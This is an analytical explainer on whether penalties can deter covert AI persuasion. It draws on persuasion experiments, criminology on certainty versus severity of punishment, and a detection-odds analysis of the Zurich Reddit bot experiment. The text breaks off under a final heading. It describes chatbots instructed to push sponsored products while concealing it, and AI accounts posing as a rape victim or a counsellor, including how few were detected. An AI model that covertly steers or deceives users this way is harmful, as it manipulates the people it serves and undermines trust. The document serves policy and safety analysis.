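# Can sanctions deter AI-enabled manipulation when the chance of detection is near zero?

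## What is covert AI persuasion, and how are penalties meant to stop it?

Covert AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do while hiding that AI, or a particular sponsor, is behind the message. Examples range from a shopping chatbot that recommends whichever product earns its owner a commission, without telling the shopper, to a program that poses as a crowd of people arguing about an election online. Governments have begun to penalize parts of this practice. A fine cannot undo a conversation that has already changed someone's vote, so the case for penalties rests largely on deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a penalty. Deterrence works only on people who expect to be punished, and the targets of covert persuasion seldom notice it and even more seldom find out who was responsible.

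### Persuasion, manipulation and hiding the source

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. One kind is rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and lets them weigh those reasons for themselves. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise to a reluctant client.

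Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes the everyday example of a man who makes a woman doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice, a tactic commonly known as gaslighting.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes an early hypothetical case of covert AI persuasion. A user tells a virtual romantic partner that he is hungry and asks what to get for dinner, and the reply names a restaurant that pays for chatbot "airtime". The reply need not contain anything false, and the restaurant may be excellent, but the user does not know that the restaurant paid for the recommendation.

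Whether that counts as manipulation is open to dispute. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and treats it as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. The philosopher Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation can also happen in the open. The dispute matters for lawmakers because a rule against manipulation and a rule against hiding the source cover different conduct. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A duty to disclose sponsors would cover a paid dinner tip, which would be unlikely to meet that threshold.

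### Who does it, and what they stand to gain

The operator of a covert persuasion campaign is the person or organisation that runs it or pays for it. There are five main kinds of operator, and they differ a good deal in what they could lose to a penalty.

A company whose chatbot covertly steers users toward a sponsor earns money from each choice it steers. It has a registered address, revenue and a reputation, so a regulator that learned of the steering would know whom to fine. Marketers running fake accounts sell the appearance of popularity. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a December 2025 University of Cambridge announcement of research in the journal *Science*, reports that about ten euros buys 200 fake comments or roughly 90,000 fake views for an ordinary post. Many of the suppliers work from places with little legal oversight.

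Domestic political operatives want votes. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) counts domestic political elites and parties among the major drivers of online disinformation, alongside foreign states. Fake-account prices offer limited evidence of the same thing. The Cambridge team found that the price of a fake account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, which they attributed to demand from influence operations, foreign or domestic.

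Foreign states may want a particular result abroad, or simply to create division. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan describe accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. Such an operator has little to fear from publicity. Schroeder and colleagues note that some may even welcome exposure, since news of manipulation can sow as much confusion as the manipulation itself. It is also unclear how much states gain from these operations. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its human-staffed operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

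The last kind is academic researchers, who want data on how people respond when they do not know they are in an experiment. For example, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on the forum site Reddit without telling users. Such researchers gain a publication, which their employer, funder and journal can each take away.

### How well it works

How much any of these operators gains depends on how far AI can shift people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Opinions moved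 by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for a system that combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, though nearly 30% of the factual claims in those chats were inaccurate, against 16% overall. One month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people an operator could hire instead, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The advantage seems to come from the volume of text AI can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write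 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the debaters. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

When the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A political operator therefore has to time the conversation close to the vote or keep repeating it, and repetition gives people more chances to notice.

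AI persuasion can change people's actions as well as the opinions they report in surveys. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI system about one of eight real petitions or, in the control group, a neutral topic. The persuasive chats raised the share who signed, with their real name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

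The experiment closest to covert persuasion in the strict sense concerns shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

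| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push them and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

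The detection score is the share of the books a shopper named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Shoppers who noticed no steering received a zero. Concealment reduced steering from 61.2% to 40.7%, but it also halved the detection score.

The label made surprisingly little difference to what people chose, a drop of less than six points that could be due to chance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, they report that a chatbot posing as a human and one that admitted to being an AI changed opinions on immigration policy equally. If hiding adds so little persuasive force, operators presumably hide for other reasons. Platforms remove accounts they recognise as fake, a known sponsor may be an embarrassment, and few people would start a conversation with a stranger's sales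 bot. A penalty for hiding only has to outweigh the extra gain from hiding, which may be much smaller than the full effect of the campaign. This evidence comes from paid study participants, who had a reason to stay and read, so it is weakest on whether hiding gets people to listen at all, which is probably where hiding helps most.

### What it costs

Writing a persuasive message with AI costs almost nothing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives a price of $0.002 to $0.004 for an AI-written scam email that draws on the victim's own social media posts, and a political message of that length should cost about the same. Chen and colleagues paid around five cents in computing for a whole conversation, but finding people to talk to cost much more. With advertisements on Meta's platforms, each conversation came to $3.68. When they offered a dollar for a chat, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw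 the advertisement got as far as two messages. They estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. That comparison favors the chatbot, because it assumes that the chatbot works as well outside a survey as in one, while campaign advertising keeps only 1% of its survey effect.

Fake accounts let an operator avoid paying for advertising, because they can join conversations that people are already having. The Cambridge researchers found that passing the text-message check platforms use to confirm a new account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The operator also does not need an AI company's servers, where staff might notice the campaign. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) simulated past campaigns, including the automated disinformation around Brexit, and estimated that ten older graphics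 chips, bought on eBay for a few thousand dollars, could handle any of them. Because these costs are so low, any financial deterrent has to come mainly from the threat of a penalty.

### How the threat of a penalty works

Someone considering running fake accounts weighs the possible gain against the risk, and holds back if the risk looks worse. This is a crude picture of how people decide, but it shows three conditions for a penalty to deter them. They must know that the rule exists and covers them, believe that breaking it could really bring a penalty, and mind the penalty. A foreign intelligence officer may know the rule and still ignore it, because no court that would fine him can collect.

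Certainty is the probability that a breach is punished. Punishing covert persuasion takes five steps. Someone has to notice the campaign, and someone has to establish which real person or organisation is behind it, which is called attribution. An authority then has to take up the case, win it and collect the penalty. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step gives the sanction probability, the chance that a breach ends in a penalty the operator actually bears. As an illustration, if each step succeeded half the time, which would be generous for most of them, only about three breaches in a hundred would end in a penalty.

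Severity is how heavy the penalty is, such as the size of a fine, the length of a prison term or the harm done by losing access to a platform. Speed is how soon the penalty follows the act. Speed gets less attention than severity or certainty, but it matters in politics because the winning side may regard a fine that arrives two years after the election as a campaign expense.

All three affect behaviour only through what the would-be offender believes. Perceived risk is his own estimate of the probability of a sanction, which may be badly wrong. A new law with a lot of press coverage can raise perceived risk before any regulator has opened a case. A campaign that runs for a year without trouble lowers it again, at least for the people who ran it. In covert persuasion, the public hears only about the operators who were caught, while experienced operators also know about the campaigns that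 went unpunished. Newcomers and outsiders may therefore overestimate the danger, while the most experienced operators are the least likely to do so.

Deterrence depends on what the operator believes, while blocking makes the act impossible or expensive regardless. A platform that deletes fake accounts is blocking, and so is an AI provider that refuses to write the messages. The Cambridge team found that passing the account check in Japan cost $4.93 on average, nearly fifty times the British price, and they attribute such high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. That obstacle hinders a foreign agent as much as a local marketer, and it works without anyone identifying them, whereas a fine can't be imposed until the operator is identified. Some measures both deter and block. A ban from a platform, for example, punishes the operator and also takes away his account, at least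 until he buys another.

The first problem with relying only on the threat of penalties is that users often don't notice the persuasion. In the shopping experiment, when the chatbot was told to conceal its purpose, about 85% of shoppers reported no steering, even when a questionnaire asked them directly. Ordinary users aren't asked, and those who become suspicious have no way to trace the sponsor.

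A penalty that is almost never imposed may change nothing, because operators learn that they can ignore it. Or it may deter only scrupulous people, who obey rules out of conscience, caution or concern for their reputation even when a breach would probably go unpunished. For example, a company lawyer might remove sponsored recommendations and a university ethics board might reject a study, while a marketer with a thousand fake accounts carries on and faces less competition.

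## Does the certainty or the severity of punishment deter more?

Most criminologists think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in the eighteenth century that the "infallibility" of punishments curbed crime better than their cruelty did. According to *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, a paper on how researchers weigh the two, penalties in his time were extremely harsh and judges applied them haphazardly, so a reformer had more to gain by asking for consistency. A law that threatens an enormous fine but that regulators almost never enforce resembles the system he criticized.

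Economic theory alone does not predict that certainty deters more than severity. In the model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and cost of punishment. Another economist, Gordon Tullock, asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years, since the expected sentence is about four days either way. Becker's answer was that it depends on the criminal's attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes risk should fear the longer sentence more, while someone who enjoys it should worry more about the higher chance of capture. So if certainty does deter more, the expected sentence alone cannot explain why, and whatever does explain it may not apply to the operator of a covert persuasion campaign.

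### Getting caught and getting punished

In *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, narrows Beccaria's principle. He points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, much like the chain from notice to collection in covert persuasion. For ordinary crime, the steps are arrest, charge, conviction and sanction, and nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns arrest. He therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the legal consequences, but he makes no such claim for the later steps.

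*Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, by Mendes and McDonald, gives 1970 averages across 31 or 32 American states, depending on the crime. These averages show how quickly the product shrinks.

| | Robbery | Burglary | Larceny (ordinary theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences cleared by an arrest | 34% | 20% | 12% |
| Convictions among those arrested | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Typical time served | about 34 months | 19–21 months | 19–21 months |
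| Expected time in prison per offence | 1.82 months | about 6 days | about 3 days |

A bicycle thief could expect an average of three days in prison per theft, although almost every thief served either no time or well over a year.

Nagin argues that there is no reason to expect equal increases in the probability of arrest and the probability of conviction after arrest to deter equally. An arrest does harm even without a conviction, because family, friends and employers hear of it. Criminologists call this the "fear of arrest", and for a person with a job and a reputation it may outweigh anything a court can do. Raising the conviction rate among people already arrested does not increase this harm.

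The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) is blunter, calling the chance of getting caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Nagin is more careful, saying that research has not shown whether policies that make prison mandatory after an arrest work. Readers can easily take the institute's wording to mean that conviction and imprisonment don't matter.

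### Threatening people with longer sentences

Nagin singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. In one, David Weisburd and two colleagues ran a randomized trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". People who didn't pay were highly likely to go to jail, so the result supports the view that certainty deters. Nagin notes, though, that the researchers did not call it the miracle of certainty. People paid to avoid something unpleasant. The court also knew every debtor's name and exactly what each one owed, while no regulator of covert persuasion has comparable information about offenders.

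Under California's "three strikes" law, people who had two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, a moderate effect for such a severe threat. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of the crimes avoided.

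The other three found no clear deterrent effect. Under Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those in cities that had similar earlier trends, and its adult homicide arrests with its juvenile ones, and found no deterrent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked in Florida crime records for a sudden drop in offending at age 18, when young people start to face adult courts and heavier penalties. They found a tiny drop that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

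Randi Hjalmarsson studied the same birthday through a national survey of young Americans. When young men reached the age of adult responsibility in their state, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing. This fits Nagin's narrower principle quite well, because reaching that age makes jail more likely after an arrest but doesn't make the police better at finding car thieves. A five-point shift may also be too small to show up in self-reported crime.

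Nagin infers diminishing returns from these studies. The first weeks or months of a possible sentence deter a good deal, while extra years added to an already long one deter very little. Evidence on young offenders who have served time is broadly similar. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom researchers interviewed for seven years. Those sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation, but the courts had sent the riskier offenders to institutions. After the researchers matched similar offenders, the difference nearly disappeared, and longer stays brought no further improvement. Young people who thought arrest more likely did reoffend less, but this is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because people who offend often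 without being caught also come to think arrest unlikely.

Harsher penalties have sometimes deterred crime, however. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) quotes the conclusions of a large review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, who find a strong response to sentence length in Italy. A pardon there had released prisoners early, on terms that added their unserved time to the sentence for any new crime. Both these prisoners and Californians with two strikes had good reason to know that they faced a specific, heavier penalty if they reoffended. According to the National Institute of Justice, most criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. Longer sentences can't deter people who don't know about them, which may explain part of severity's poor record.

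### Putting more police on the street

The case for certainty rests mainly on studies of policing, because the earlier evidence was unreliable. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states and found that crime was lower where a larger share of crimes led to prison. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, describe two reasons to distrust this finding. First, crime also affects punishment, since a wave of burglaries can overwhelm the courts. Second, both measures depend on the number of recorded crimes. If a state's police fail to record many burglaries, its crime rate will look low and its prison admissions per recorded burglary will look high, so poor records alone can make certainty appear to deter crime.

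Researchers have since looked for sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime. Washington, for example, raised its terror alert level four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly went up by half each time, and Jonathan Klick and Tabarrok found that crime there fell. In Cincinnati, after an officer shot an unarmed man in 2001, police made fewer arrests for minor offences amid riots and a federal investigation, and Lan Shi documented a substantial rise in crime.

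In their review *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary conclude that crime responds to police numbers, but that there is far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Their best guess is that 10% more police would reduce violent crime by roughly 4% and property crime by roughly 2% (elasticities of about −0.4 and −0.2). In an earlier paper on American cities from 1960 to 2010, they corrected for errors in police counts and estimated an elasticity of about −0.5 for all crimes weighted by their cost. It is unclear how much of this effect is deterrence, because more officers also lock up more offenders.

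Where police patrol also matters. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of these "hot spots", and crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. Nagin cites a review of nine similar evaluations, seven of which showed significant reductions, with no sign that crime had moved nearby. But a Cato Institute research brief describes a police force whose extra patrols did not reduce crime. From October 2013, the force used a fixed rule to send these patrols to selected areas for exactly seven days at a time. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even half the effect that two well-known earlier studies had found after terrorist attacks.

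Nagin's distinction between two police roles bears directly on covert persuasion. Police act as "apprehension agents" when they track down someone who has already committed a crime, and as "sentinels" when their visible presence stops a person from trying. He regards the sentinel role as the main source of deterrence from policing and finds little strong evidence that the apprehension role deters. For example, faster responses to emergency calls have not led to more arrests, probably because most people call well after the offender has left. He thinks better investigation probably does not raise the risk of arrest much either.

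### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald argue that comparing certainty with severity is a mistake, because deterrence theory multiplies the chances of arrest and conviction by the length of the sentence. An arrest rate of 40%, a conviction rate of 50% and a ten-year sentence make an expected punishment of two years. If any of the three falls to zero, so does the expected punishment. If severity didn't matter, they argue, courts could release every convict without affecting crime.

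Statistical methods may also have hidden the effect of severity. Many researchers entered arrest rates, conviction rates and sentence lengths into their equations as separate terms to be added, although in the theory they are multiplied. Mendes and McDonald looked at 39 published analyses and found that 13 of the 15 that added the terms showed no effect of severity, while 15 of the 24 that multiplied them did show one. They then reanalysed the 1970 data on American states from which two earlier researchers had concluded that severity had a negligible effect. This time they used a single measure of expected time in prison, which had a significant deterrent effect on robbery, burglary and larceny.

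The logic is sound, and Nagin accepts its core when he writes that certainty has to lead to something distasteful. The data are much weaker, because they compare states at one moment and crime also shapes punishment. Mendes and McDonald checked whether their result arose only because the number of offences appears on both sides of their equation, and the effect survived. But that kind of check cannot show whether tough sentences reduced crime or whether states with little crime could afford tough sentences. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) has the same limitation. It surveys older research and reports a median elasticity of about −0.7 for certainty and −0.4 for severity across 20 cross-sectional studies. Taken at face value, those figures imply that severity has a weaker but still considerable effect.

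A penalty that is certain but trivial can fail to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* reports a 20-week experiment at Israeli day-care centres, some of which began in the fifth week to charge parents a small fine for arriving ten or more minutes late. Staff could hardly miss a late parent, so detection was almost certain, yet lateness rose sharply. The usual explanation is that parents began to treat the fine as the price of a service. A company could treat a small fine for an undisclosed sponsorship in much the same way.

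Traffic offences give the best field evidence that the size of a fine matters. In *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines*, Bar-ilan and Sacerdote (2004) found through a series of experiments in Israel and San Francisco that drivers ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. Younger drivers and drivers of older cars responded most. People with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights than others but responded just as strongly to the higher fine. *The Response to Large and Small Penalties*, which also draws on red-light experiments, puts the elasticity with respect to the fine at roughly −0.20, which means that doubling a fine would cut violations by about 13%. When two American cities installed red-light cameras, violations halved. The cameras probably multiplied the chance of a ticket many times over, so their effect can't be compared directly with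 that of doubling a fine.

Laboratory experiments can compare equal increases in certainty and severity, and in them severity tends to deter more. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the penalty deterred participants more than an equivalent rise in the probability of punishment. Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, investigated why field researchers usually find the opposite. The standard explanations are that criminals may enjoy risk, may care little about the future, or may be deterred mainly by the shame of getting caught, whatever the sentence. The experiment excluded impatience and shame by design, which left attitudes to risk. Participants who disliked risk were more deterred by severity, as Becker's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that people who seek risk are more deterred by certainty, but this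 held only when sanctions were both very severe and very frequent. It did not hold when the offence was profitable or broke even on average.

Not every experiment finds that severity deters more. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021), in *The relative effectiveness of punishment severity and risk of apprehension*, let people report their own quiz scores for a reward and found less cheating when the risk of exposure was higher, even though cheats lost only what they would have gained. Still, the results of Friesen and of Engel and Nagin make it likely that certainty deters more in the field because of factors that laboratory experiments leave out, such as delay and stigma. *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization* (Mungan, 2017) offers a theoretical model of the role of stigma, in which a criminal record does most of its social damage the first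 time, so repeat offenders have less to fear from a further conviction.

### Planned offences and companies

Most of the policing studies examine street offenders, such as burglars and gang members, who are poor proxies for a marketing firm. Entorf summarises a meta-analysis of 700 studies, with 7,822 estimates, that compared offences by median t-value. A t-value measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and values beyond about −2 usually count as significant. Speeding (−2.2), tax evasion and severe theft (both −2.1) and fraud (−2.0) fitted deterrence theory best. Sexual assault (−0.5), manslaughter and drug dealing (both 0.0) fitted it badly. Covert persuasion for profit resembles tax evasion and fraud far more than manslaughter, so its operators may respond more to sanctions than street offenders do.

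The same meta-analysis may conflict with Nagin's claim about apprehension. The median t-value was −3.5 when researchers measured certainty as convictions per reported crime, and −1.9 when they used the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police regard as solved. Conviction might therefore matter more than Nagin allows. But both measures divide by reported crimes, so both are open to the record-keeping error that he and Durlauf describe.

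There is little research on deterring companies. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, a summary of the behavioural research, notes that the best work on deterrence concerns individuals who commit street crime and violence, and it finds even that work largely inconclusive. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023), one of the few direct comparisons for firms, studied wastewater from chemical plants with permits under the US Clean Water Act. It found that certainty and severity both deterred pollution when both were high. Chemical plants are unusually easy to police because each has a fixed address and a permit, and an inspector who finds pollution in its outflow knows whom to fine.

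### How far this applies to covert persuasion

The numerical estimates transfer worst to cases where detection is near zero. An elasticity describes a proportional response near the conditions in which someone measured it, and in the 1970 figures even larceny carried about a one in eight chance of arrest. Taken literally, Entorf's −0.7 implies that doubling the chance of punishment cuts offending by almost 40%, whether the chance rises from 10% to 20% or from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. For a marketer who expects a €50,000 fine if caught, the first increase adds €5,000 to the expected cost of a campaign and the second adds €5. It is unreasonable to expect the same response to both. At very low probabilities, the response may also depend on whether the risk is large enough for people to notice.

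The policing studies also measure a kind of enforcement that hardly exists online. Investigators at platforms and regulators usually start from messages that a covert campaign has already sent and try to work out who paid for them. That is the work of an apprehension agent, where Nagin finds the least evidence of deterrence. The nearest thing to a sentinel is probably an automated check when someone opens an account, but there the operator risks losing the account rather than facing a penalty. Visible police may deter robbers but do little to deter swindlers. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply while crimes such as fraud changed much less, though one wartime episode can't prove much.

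Nagin's principle is about the apprehension of a person, and the equivalent for covert persuasion is attribution. A platform that deletes a thousand fake accounts without learning who ran them has detected the campaign but caught nobody, and the operator has lost accounts that cost a few cents each to verify. If the platform does identify the operator, the effect depends heavily on who it is. A software company that a newspaper names as the sponsor of a deceptive chatbot suffers before any court has ruled, much as an arrested person with a job and neighbours does. An anonymous account seller or a foreign government has much less to lose from exposure.

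There is a case for giving severity more weight for companies than the street-crime research does. Impatience helps explain why long sentences do little to deter young offenders, but covert campaigns take planning, and a firm with a legal department can take account of a fine that may arrive in three years. Its lawyers also know the maximum penalty, which most burglars do not. The laboratory experiments, which involve money but no shame or delay, may resemble such a firm's situation more closely than hot-spots policing does. But Friesen raised penalties that participants had some real chance of paying, and the chemical plants responded where enforcement was already frequent as well as severe.

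Experience probably weakens deterrence for people who are rarely caught. A review by NSI (2024), a US research firm, confirms that behaviour follows perceived rather than actual risk, and according to Mapping Ignorance, occasional offenders lower their estimate of that risk as they offend without consequence. A burglar who keeps offending will eventually be arrested, which raises his estimate again. In the Pathways interviews, young offenders who were arrested also raised their estimates, though only slightly. Someone who runs hidden campaigns for years may never be arrested, so his estimate can keep falling until he ignores the penalty, whatever its size.

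The red-light experiments come closest to testing an enormous penalty with a tiny probability. Every driver who runs a red light risks a crash, which can do far more harm than any fine. Many drivers took that risk anyway, but a higher fine or a camera at the junction persuaded a good share of them to stop. One reading is that people give little weight to a remote disaster and a lot to a likely nuisance, in which case a law that relies on huge fines that hardly anyone pays would deter poorly. But the drivers may also have believed that they could judge when a junction was clear, and an experienced operator of a manipulation campaign has similar grounds for confidence about avoiding detection.

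## How likely is a covert AI persuader to be caught?

The chance is probably very small for most kinds of campaign, though nobody can measure it directly. To detect and attribute a campaign, someone must notice a message, recognise it as AI-written or secretly sponsored, link it to the rest of the campaign and trace the campaign to a real person or organisation. For a penalty to follow, that operator must also be within reach of a court or regulator.

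The separate chances multiply, as they do in the later steps. The table uses invented numbers for two operators, one running a network of fake accounts and the other a company whose shopping chatbot favours products that earn it a commission.

| Step | Fake-account network | Company's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices something odd | 60% | 60% |
| They recognise it as covert persuasion | 50% | 20% |
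| Someone links it to the rest of the campaign | 40% | 50% |
| Investigators trace the real operator | 20% | 95% |
| The operator is within legal reach | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 1.2% | 5.1% |

None of the figures in the middle column is very low on its own, but together they mean that only about one network in 83 reaches a regulator who could act. The regulator must then take up the case, win it and collect the penalty. If each of these three steps succeeded half the time, the probability of a sanction would be 0.15% for the network and 0.64% for the company. Greatly improving a single step does little to raise the total. If users noticed every fake-account campaign, the network's chance of reaching a regulator would rise only from 1.2% to 2%.

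The company is far easier to trace, but its customers have more trouble recognising what it does, because each sees one conversation and a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one. Some cases also skip steps, as when an employee reports his employer or a platform uses technical data to connect a group of accounts before any user has noticed a message.

### The University of Zurich experiment

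The best evidence on the early steps comes from a campaign whose operators confessed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from accounts that posed as ordinary users. The forum has nearly four million users, who post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

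The team's own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes assigning each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For "generic" replies, the AI saw only the post. For "personalised" replies, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI model had guessed from their posting history. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and an account posted it after a short random delay.

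Many replies included an invented life story. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement in which the forum's moderators told users about the experiment, lists one account that claimed to be a rape victim, another that posed as a trauma counsellor and a third that posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total as 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of just under 8%. The draft reports higher rates because it analyses only 478 posts, leaving out those that disappeared later. In that sample, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The audience may have included other bots, which would weaken any claim about persuading people. But the accounts fitted in well enough to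 collect more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

Reddit was much better than its users at detecting the bots. Ho (2025), in the Washington Post report *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, gives the researchers' account. They started with 34 accounts, and Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, so those accounts could still read the forum but nobody else saw their posts. The other 13 continued to post about 10 to 15 times a day on a forum with roughly 7,000 posts a day. (That must be their combined total, since 1,783 comments in four months is about 15 a day.) Neither Reddit nor the researchers have said how Reddit detected the 21 accounts. Automated spam filters are the most likely explanation, because the bans came so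 early.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, quote Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, as saying that the company detected "many of these fake accounts". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Lee also said that Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over. These statements can both be true, because Reddit could tell that 21 accounts were fake without knowing that they belonged together, that AI wrote their posts or that a university ran them. The operators lost 62% of their accounts to bans in two weeks but still finished the experiment.

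The team finally identified itself by writing to the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the comments that the moderators later released, dates the first message to 17 March 2025. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, waited for an answer and told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish. Even then the public did not learn the researchers' names, because they had asked to stay anonymous and the moderators removed comments that speculated about who they were. There is no evidence in the record that anyone was close to finding them before they wrote to the moderators.

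### What four months of silence implies

If users really flagged none of the 1,783 comments, the true flag rate must be low, but it could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which *n* trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no flags, and solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,783 comments, the limit is about 0.17%, or one flag in every 590 comments.

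This bound assumes that the Zurich researchers would have known about every flag, but a user could have complained privately to the moderators. It also assumes that people who suspected a bot were free to say so. In their announcement, the moderators had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop users from discussing the fake accounts in that thread, so a suspicious user had a reason to keep quiet in an ordinary thread. The figure is best read as a limit on public accusations, since private suspicion could have been much more common.

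The number of comments people could see is also uncertain. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, so it must include some from accounts that Reddit had hidden. The upper bound on the chance of detection per comment is 0.20% if all 1,532 comments are counted, and 0.28% if only the draft's 1,061 posts are.

The assumption that trials are independent matters more, because people suspect accounts as well as comments. A reader who opens a suspicious account's history may flag everything in it. If the 13 surviving accounts are the trials, the same reasoning shows only that the chance of users publicly exposing an account over the whole experiment was below about 21%, which is a much weaker conclusion.

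### Many messages give many chances

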